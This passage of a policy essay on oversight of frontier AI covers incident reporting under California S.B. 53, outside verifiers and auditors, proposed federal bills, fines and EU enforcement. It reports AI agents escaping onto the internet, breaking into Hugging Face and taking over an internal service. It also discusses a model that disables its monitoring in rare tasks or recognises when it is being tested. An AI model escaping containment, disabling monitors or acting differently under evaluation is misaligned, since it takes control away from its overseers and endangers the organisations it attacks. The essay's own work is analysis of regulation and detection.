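Some of the gap may have innocent explanations. OpenAI has been publishing cases in batches, so it may have intended to release more. Investigators and the company may also have counted differently, since several agents escaping together could be counted as one incident or many. Some of the 53 or so unpublished cases may have been trivial. Outsiders cannot tell whether these explanations hold, since OpenAI, according to the state, has not answered its detailed questions about the unpublished cases.

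OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described the company's efforts since July as extensive and transparent. They included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general. The parts of his statement that news organisations quoted do not address the count of 80.

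Some of the facts are well established, because OpenAI has described the Hugging Face break-in in detail and disclosed other cases. The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what the company told it. California also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation, misled the public about its safety practices and discouraged employees from speaking up. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested any of these allegations.

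Even so, the two numbers suggest that an official who can demand an answer learns of more incidents than one who waits for a company to publish them. They are weaker evidence for S.B. 53, because the state obtained the higher figure through an investigation, after the public already knew of a problem. Other states had no routine way to find out either. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

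On 18 September, Newsom ordered a review that asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Two weeks earlier, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws had called on the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but their appeal suggests they doubted their own laws were enough for now.

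### Promises too vague to break

S.B. 53 has had a more visible effect on companies' paperwork. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its voluntary policy, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework. The document with legal force can be narrower than the voluntary one, as OpenAI's limited coverage of internal use shows.

This is a predictable response to a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises. Suppose M's developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework:

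- "We will monitor internal use of M with measures appropriate to the risk."
- "Automated monitors will check every internal session in which M can use tools, and staff will stop the session if they cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes."

An investigator could use the developer's logs to prove a breach of the second promise. To prove a breach of the first, she would have to show that the measures were inappropriate, and the developer could easily find experts who disagreed. A cautious lawyer would recommend putting the first promise in the legal document and either keeping the second in the voluntary policy or leaving it out altogether. S.B. 53 could therefore make published promises less precise than they were when nobody enforced them.

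A company can still be sued over voluntary promises that mislead the public. California's lawsuit, for example, alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. But the state must prove deception, which is usually harder than proving that a company missed a 30-minute limit.

Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early, because they will shape how the state manages risk for years. Newsom's advisers have since gone further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards would prevent companies from promising almost nothing, but they could go out of date quickly.

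Less drastically, the state could specify which questions a framework has to answer with a number or a yes or no, such as what share of internal sessions the company monitors, how long a serious alert may go unresolved, and who can stop a test. Each developer would choose its own answers, but outsiders could compare them, and an unusually weak answer would embarrass the developer.

### Redaction and unread reports

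S.B. 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the original text for five years. Some redaction is necessary, since a report on whether M can help design a pathogen shouldn't include instructions for doing so. But a company can also use these exceptions to hide an embarrassing test result, and the public can't distinguish that from a legitimate redaction.

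Redacted answers may contain little information. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The obvious solution is to have two versions of each document, a full one for officials and a redacted one for everyone else. Officials could then check whether the company had a good reason for each deletion. They would need secure systems, because spies would want the full versions.

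Fuller reports are useful only if someone reads them. Ziosi and colleagues name how to triage incident information as another early choice for California. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and an official needed three days to read, check and follow up each one, the work would take 1,440 working days a year, or roughly seven full-time staff. If each developer also reported ten near misses for every incident, and each near miss took as long to handle, the state would need about 70 more people.

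Near misses are still worth collecting because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. LawAI recommends that developers report them, along with any other incident they consider important to public safety. The state could let developers report most near misses on a short standard form once a month and require full reports only when a model leaves the developer's systems or tampers with its monitoring. It should also count each event once, however many agents take part. Otherwise, the attack on Hugging Face could have produced about 700 reports.

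Cal OES needs staff who can recognise which reports are important. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. As a state agency, Cal OES will struggle to match those companies' salaries.

Cal OES also can't share much of what it learns. S.B. 53 allows it and the attorney general to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers with the same weakness. The public gets only an annual summary of the incidents in aggregate. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to send confidential alerts to developers and promptly publish anonymised findings. The nuclear industry's inspection body already circulates such private warnings, and AI developers also have problems in common. For example, models from both OpenAI and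 Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems.

Developers may write more candid reports if reporting doesn't count against them. In the EU, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. LawAI suggests considering a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report. That protection should cover only the act of reporting and honest mistakes, so that a company that knowingly ran dangerous tests can't escape punishment by reporting them afterwards.

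### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities that a developer has left an incident out of its reports. S.B. 53 protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks posed by frontier models. Illinois has similar protections, including notice of employees' rights and an internal channel for anonymous reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison lists no equivalent in New York's law.

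The AI Office offers a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and anyone can complain to the Office about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. These channels are useful because people outside a company sometimes see the problem first, as they did with the German wiki.

California's whistleblower protections leave out contractors and former employees, a significant gap that Newsom's advisers recommend closing. Both groups may know as much as the staff the law already protects. Contractors may have access to a model's test results, and a researcher may decide to speak only after resigning.

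Protection from retaliation helps only if employees know what to report. An OpenAI employee who saw agents escape onto the internet in May 2026 might have read S.B. 53 and concluded that the company had nothing to report because nobody had been hurt. A broader definition of an incident would make it easier for that employee to recognise that the company was breaking the law.

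## Testing models and inspecting developers

If an employee warns the authorities that a developer's report is false, somebody still has to check the claim by testing the model, or by reading the developer's records and questioning its staff. A government can do this in its own laboratory or place evaluators inside the company. It can also license outside organisations, called independent verifiers, or leave each developer to hire an auditor.

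These people need different access depending on what they want to find out. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. She may learn only that the public version refuses to answer, so she also needs a version without the safeguards, enough computing power to let it reason at length, and biologists who can judge its answers. If she wants to know whether the developer's staff act on alarms, she needs old alerts, logs and interviews, because testing the model will tell her almost nothing about that. A laboratory that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 might have confirmed that it was good at hacking, but would not have discovered that staff had looked into an alarm on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

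### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluates models from five developers under voluntary agreements. Taxpayers fund its work. It has no legal authority to regulate, as Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation points out, so it can report a problem to the developer but can't delay a release.

Tests of this kind can still make a product safer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both sides wanted the fix, and it required very little of OpenAI. An agreement is less useful when acting on a finding would delay a valuable release by months.

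President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The order also stated that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

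The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the government decides which models to request access to. National security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model reaches the threshold. If it does, the government asks a participating developer for access. Trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get the model before the public.

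The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests involving federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for funding. The order is also narrower in scope than most company frameworks. It focuses on hacking, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at virology could fall below the threshold.

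### Whether developers can really refuse

American developers don't formally need permission to release a model, but the government can still cut off access to one, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable ten days after Trump signed the order. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The block applied only to non-US citizens, but a company that can't verify its users' citizenship might have to withdraw a model from everyone.

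The events of June give developers a good reason to offer their next models for review. Google did so with Gemini 4 Argon in September. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

That probably doesn't describe every release. Google may have wanted the government's help in finding faults, so its participation doesn't prove that it felt compelled. But for the most capable models, review has come close to being a condition of release, and it has some of the drawbacks of licensing without the protections. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria and can appeal a refusal. Under the present arrangement, the test is classified, and the government's strongest means of pressure is a law that Congress wrote for another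 purpose. The public also can't tell whether officials cleared a model, found problems and let it through, or never looked at it.

### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

The European Union has a clearer legal power. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer is complying. The Office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after its panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

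The Commission can demand access to a model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, so the developer doesn't choose who examines its model. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards or make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

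These rules don't require approval before release, so a developer can put M on the market and the AI Office may begin its evaluation months later. The power to evaluate models is better suited to checking a suspicious report than to discovering a danger that nobody has reported.

### Five federal proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to make outside checks compulsory.

| Proposal | Who does the checking | Who may stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
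|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed verifiers for very large developers, hired auditors for large ones | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | In House committees since 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Licensed verifiers | Commerce Department | Summary published 19 November, no bill text a week later |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, if it finishes its review on time | In House committees since 10 November |
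| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is the closest to Trump's order, but it would make the voluntary review mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and again after a substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the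 NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with deployment.

This last rule protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also allows unreviewed releases when the agency is short of staff. Suppose six developers each submit four models or major updates a year. At 30 days each, the 24 reviews would keep about two teams busy all year, or four if every review needed the extension. An NSA with only one team would leave at least half the models unreviewed. A developer might also hand over documents slowly and wait for the deadline to pass. Congress could prevent that by starting the 30 days only when the NSA has everything it asked for, and by requiring the agency to announce when a review has run out of time.

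Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have the opposite default, with developers unable to release an advanced model until it had approval. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to the news release that Targeted News Service carried. Under this kind of law, a model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. That is safer for the public when the model is dangerous, but a regulator would rarely be blamed for the benefits lost by delaying a harmless one, so it might well be too cautious. Approval before release also does not cover the months when the developer's own staff use the model, unless the law adds a separate step for internal use.

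The SAFE AI Act includes that step. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is separate from a SAFE AI Act proposed by Senator Mark Warner. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the recent bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

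An evaluator who works at the company every day can learn things that a visitor misses. She might hear that an alarm has gone off and ask why the test is still running. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at each plant for similar reasons. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" in companies and giving the government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Schiff had also praised independent monitors inside companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), though his own bill relies on outside verifiers. Evaluators may come to see matters as their hosts do, or hope to work for them later. Rotating them between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would help, but would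 mean losing some who know a developer's systems well.

The draft's worst weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, by which time AI systems may be doing much of the research that produces their successors. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but wouldn't have evaluators in place to identify which one to halt.

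### Verifiers and auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and a verifier assesses the quality of the framework itself.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require an annual audit of every large developer. The auditor would have access to all records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

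The bill is unclear about whether officials would see unredacted audit reports. The clauses on audits give them the redacted report, but a later clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary, the official in charge, an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing. Congress should make clear that the later clause prevails, so that officials can check the redactions.

Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, and King says it would do so every six months. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. It could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. It could also lose it if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it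 had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored.

That exception rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but it could encourage them to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of. An official who received 200 recommendations might miss the three that mattered. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings and say which ones should delay a release.

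Neither the auditor nor the verifier could stop a model. Suppose a verifier concludes that M poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office explains the procedure:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts M's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
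3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June. Federal officials could also restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, so the government could no longer improvise with export law for that purpose.

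But the threshold for acting is high. The bill uses the same measure of catastrophe as S.B. 53: at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the Secretary had heard in late May that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet without permission, the Secretary would have struggled to find that a catastrophe was impending. The policy group ARI objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. ARI also expects the market for verifiers to take years to set up, while the July version of the bill would have displaced state laws immediately.

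Broadband Breakfast reports that the 19 November revision addresses the objection about state laws by leaving more protective ones in force. The revision keeps the verifiers. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three strongest bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer could choose and pay its own auditor or verifier. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment for an audit could not depend on its result. King expects competition to improve quality, since no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of one that did biased work.

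A developer might also avoid a verifier known for being strict, and there is good evidence from another industry that this matters. The Indian state of Gujarat requires an annual environmental audit of its more heavily polluting factories. Traditionally, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested a different system.

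They kept the usual arrangement at about half the factories, chosen at random. At the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them all a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest improvement. The owners had some reason to respond, because the regulator could close a factory that polluted too much.

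The auditors in the second group got all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the central fund from the effects of random assignment and repeated measurements. It does show how badly an audit can fail when the auditor's customer is the one being audited. A rule like the FRONTIER Act's ban on paying for a good result would not have been enough in Gujarat, where a strict auditor's main fear was presumably losing next year's contract.

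AI developers would have even more power over their verifiers than the factories had. Only a few companies would fall into the bill's top tier, so a verifier might get half its income from one of them. Congress could copy the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy, paying verifiers from it, and having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers. Random assignment every year would waste time, because a verifier needs months to learn a developer's systems, but a fixed term of three years would avoid most of that lost time. The FRONTIER Act already requires annual reports to Congress on verifiers' independence. These could reveal a problem, but developers would still have the same power over their verifiers.

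Under other proposals, companies would pay for testing but not choose who does it. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would use companies' fees to fund a public authority that oversees testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The White House accord, by contrast, lets its signatories hire their own auditors. Investigators whom the company doesn't pay aren't necessarily independent either. OpenAI didn't pay the researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in, but it decided what they could publish about its confidential information.

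### Finding the staff and agreeing on the tests

Government evaluators aren't paid by the companies they evaluate, but there are few of them. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. The government may also lack the capacity, because most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Placing five evaluators at each of six developers would cost $15 million a year, assuming $500,000 per evaluator including equipment and support. That is small by the industry's standards. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to King, who wants Congress to invest heavily in it. Recruiting evaluators would be harder than funding them, because federal pay can't compete with what developers offer. Borrowing staff from universities and hiring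 specialists for a year or two would help, though some of the specialists would then return to companies they had inspected.

The bill introduced in July did little to solve this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary who would run the system. That official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a modified model counts as new. Because the office would start with no staff, it would probably have to rely on developers and would-be verifiers for advice on all three.

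Even well-staffed inspectors would lack an agreed test for AI models. Gujarat's engineers could repeat an auditor's measurement because everyone knew how to measure smoke, but two competent laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same AI model because one gives it better tools, more time or clearer instructions. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and use them to judge whether safeguards reach an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might count a possible cancer drug among those benefits while another might not, and a developer free to choose between them would prefer the first.

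The SAFE AI Act would have the government set the standards, which would make results easier to compare. But developers can train models to do well on a published test, and a secret test like the NSA's is hard for outsiders to criticise. A regulator could publish its methods and the level a model must reach, keep the questions secret, and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the evaluations. It would have to replace the questions often.

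### What a passed test proves

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by drawing it out, but failing to find such an ability is much weaker evidence that it is absent, especially if the behaviour is rare.

Suppose M, working as an agent, tries to disable its monitoring in one task in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). She would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers then gave M a million tasks a day, it would make an attempt in about 100 of them.

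Running 30,000 short tasks within a 30-day review is feasible. If each task takes M several hours, running them all becomes expensive, and people or other AI models have to read the results. The calculation also assumes that M behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is doubtful if M can recognise the test. Inspectors can look for signs of rare misbehaviour in the logs of real use, but only if their access continues after release.

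Newer models are also harder to monitor, so a legal right of access does not guarantee a reliable result. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, makes this point in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but she still supports audits. If evaluators can't rule out a danger by testing, the developer's security and its response to alarms matter more, and an inspector can check both without fully understanding the model.

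### Prospects in Congress

None of the five proposals is close to becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Republican Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's authors, hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

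The new Congress will be more favourable to regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and encouraged it to police itself. In its forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

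Republican support therefore matters more than the strength of a bill's text. Maloy backs the SAFE AI Act, and Lawler backs the American AI Security Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the original with him, has said they are still talking. The MONITOR Act will probably be the hardest to pass, because it would create the kind of licensing that Trump's own order disclaimed. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel. Lieu, who is about to join the House leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

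Outside auditing may have the best chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience in September that auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates. Developers may find outside auditors easier to accept than government evaluators, partly because the version they have seen would let them choose the auditor.

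## Setting penalties and using them

In the game with two developers, any expected penalty above 3 made both of them test. Likewise, a fine deters a real company from a breach when the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds what the company gains from the breach.

### Fines and the value of a week

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a developer of that size could skip a week of testing to release a model a week early, and that this raised the week's revenue by 5%, or $65 million. Suppose also that the regulator has an even chance of finding out.

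A fine of $1 million then costs the developer $0.5 million in expectation. Even if the regulator detected every breach, the developer would still come out $64 million ahead. An EU fine can reach 3% of annual revenue. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion and the expected cost about $1 billion. A fine that large would deter the breach even if the chance of detection were only one in thirty.

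These figures are rough. Revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Waiting a week may only postpone sales, which would make the gain from skipping the wait smaller than $65 million, or it may let a rival win customers permanently, which would make the gain larger. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would also deter some breaches without any fine. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it would probably not impose the maximum for one skipped week. Even a fine of a tenth of the maximum would have an expected cost of about $100 million to the developer.

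Fast growth weakens the European fine more than any of this. The maximum depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million and the expected cost would be $84 million. That still exceeds the gain, but the fine would stop deterring if the chance of detection fell below 39%.

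American fines are much smaller. The table below applies each maximum to the same skipped week. The S.B. 53 figure comes from the law firm O'Melveny, and the New York figures are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act. The figures for the two federal bills come from their sponsors, in Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) and Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

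| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected cost of skipping a week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $1 billion |
| California S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | $1 million per violation per day | $3.5 million |
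| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | $7 million |

The last column assumes that the law requires the test and that the skipped week counts as one violation. S.B. 53 requires the test only if the developer's own framework promises it, and the AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about being able to shut a system down. A prosecutor could count each skipped test as a separate violation, but at $1 million each, it would take more than 130 violations for the penalties to exceed the gain.

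Low fixed fines protect a smaller developer from being ruined by a mistake, but a company earning at Anthropic's rate takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would spare the small developer and still matter to the large one. Congress could base the fine on revenue from the latest quarter instead of the previous year, to keep up with fast-growing companies.

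### A lower fine for owning up

Large fines give developers a reason to hide what went wrong. A regulator can reduce that problem by fining a developer less if it reports its own breach, but the discount has to be the right size.

Suppose the full fine is $200 million and the chance of detection is again 50%. Hiding the breach then has an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer will report it only if the reduced fine is below $100 million. But if the reduced fine is below $65 million, the developer can profit by skipping the tests on purpose and reporting the breach afterwards. The reduced fine therefore has to be between $65 million and $100 million.

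If the regulator detects only one breach in ten, hiding a breach costs the developer just $20 million on average, and no reduced fine meets both conditions unless the full fine exceeds $650 million. Better detection therefore allows both lower fines and more honest reporting, which is a good argument for spending money on inspectors. A developer gains nothing from an accident, so the regulator could waive the fine entirely if the developer reports it promptly.

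### Orders to restrict or stop a model

Regulators have to guess a company's gain from a breach to set a fine, but not to issue an order. If a developer releases a model a week early and the regulator makes it withdraw the model until it finishes the tests, the developer loses the head start, whatever it was worth. The order also ends the danger, whereas a company can pay a fine and leave the model running. This matters most for catastrophic risks, since no developer could afford a fine proportionate to the harm.

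The AI Office can already seek such orders, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power in emergencies. S.B. 53 provides only for fines, so California has to use other laws if it wants a judge to make a developer change its conduct.

Penalties must make defying an order worse for a developer than obeying it. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would not be enough on its own. A developer with Anthropic's revenue takes in about $185 million a day, and if most of that came from the system under the order, paying the fine would be much cheaper than shutting down. Openly defying the government might also drive customers away, and a court could hold the company's executives in contempt. The FRONTIER Act goes further. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, breaching an emergency order could mean a civil penalty of up to $10 million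 and up to ten years in prison. A company can absorb the $10 million, but its managers would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

Regulators may hesitate to use a strong order when hospitals and businesses depend on the model, so they also need milder ones, such as closing the model to new users or switching off one capability. An order is easiest to justify before release. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. No authority knew about this, but if one had ordered the company to stop its hacking evaluation that day, hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed.

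### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. The office had gained the power to enforce the AI Act against such developers three weeks earlier. Mondaq gives the date of the requests as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that she published the post that weekend.

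The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to the news service MLex. Some covered safety: how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them once they are on the market. In others, the Commission asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they comply with copyright law. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa.

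Each document was titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of revenue, as Mondaq reports, not the 1% that Lawfare gives. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for withholding information as for breaking the main rules. This is sensible, because a developer with a serious breach to hide would withhold information if the fine for doing so were lower.

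The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

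A case would test whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about this in October. The Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, but Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks like the better approach, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to deal with risks from development as well as use. As with incident reporting, the case would be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's unreleased research model.

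KultureGeek reports that in Anthropic's incidents, the company's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave Claude real internet access. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so it would have to decide how much of Irregular's mistake to blame on Anthropic. If developers could escape all responsibility by hiring a contractor, they would have a reason to outsource their riskiest tests.

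The AI Office has few people for this work, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Discussions can fix an honest misunderstanding faster than a formal case, but they depend on what the developer chooses to reveal. An open letter from three advocacy groups and several researchers and MEPs, described by Uuk, urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results for itself. It also calls on the Commission to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the information requests justify it.

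### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

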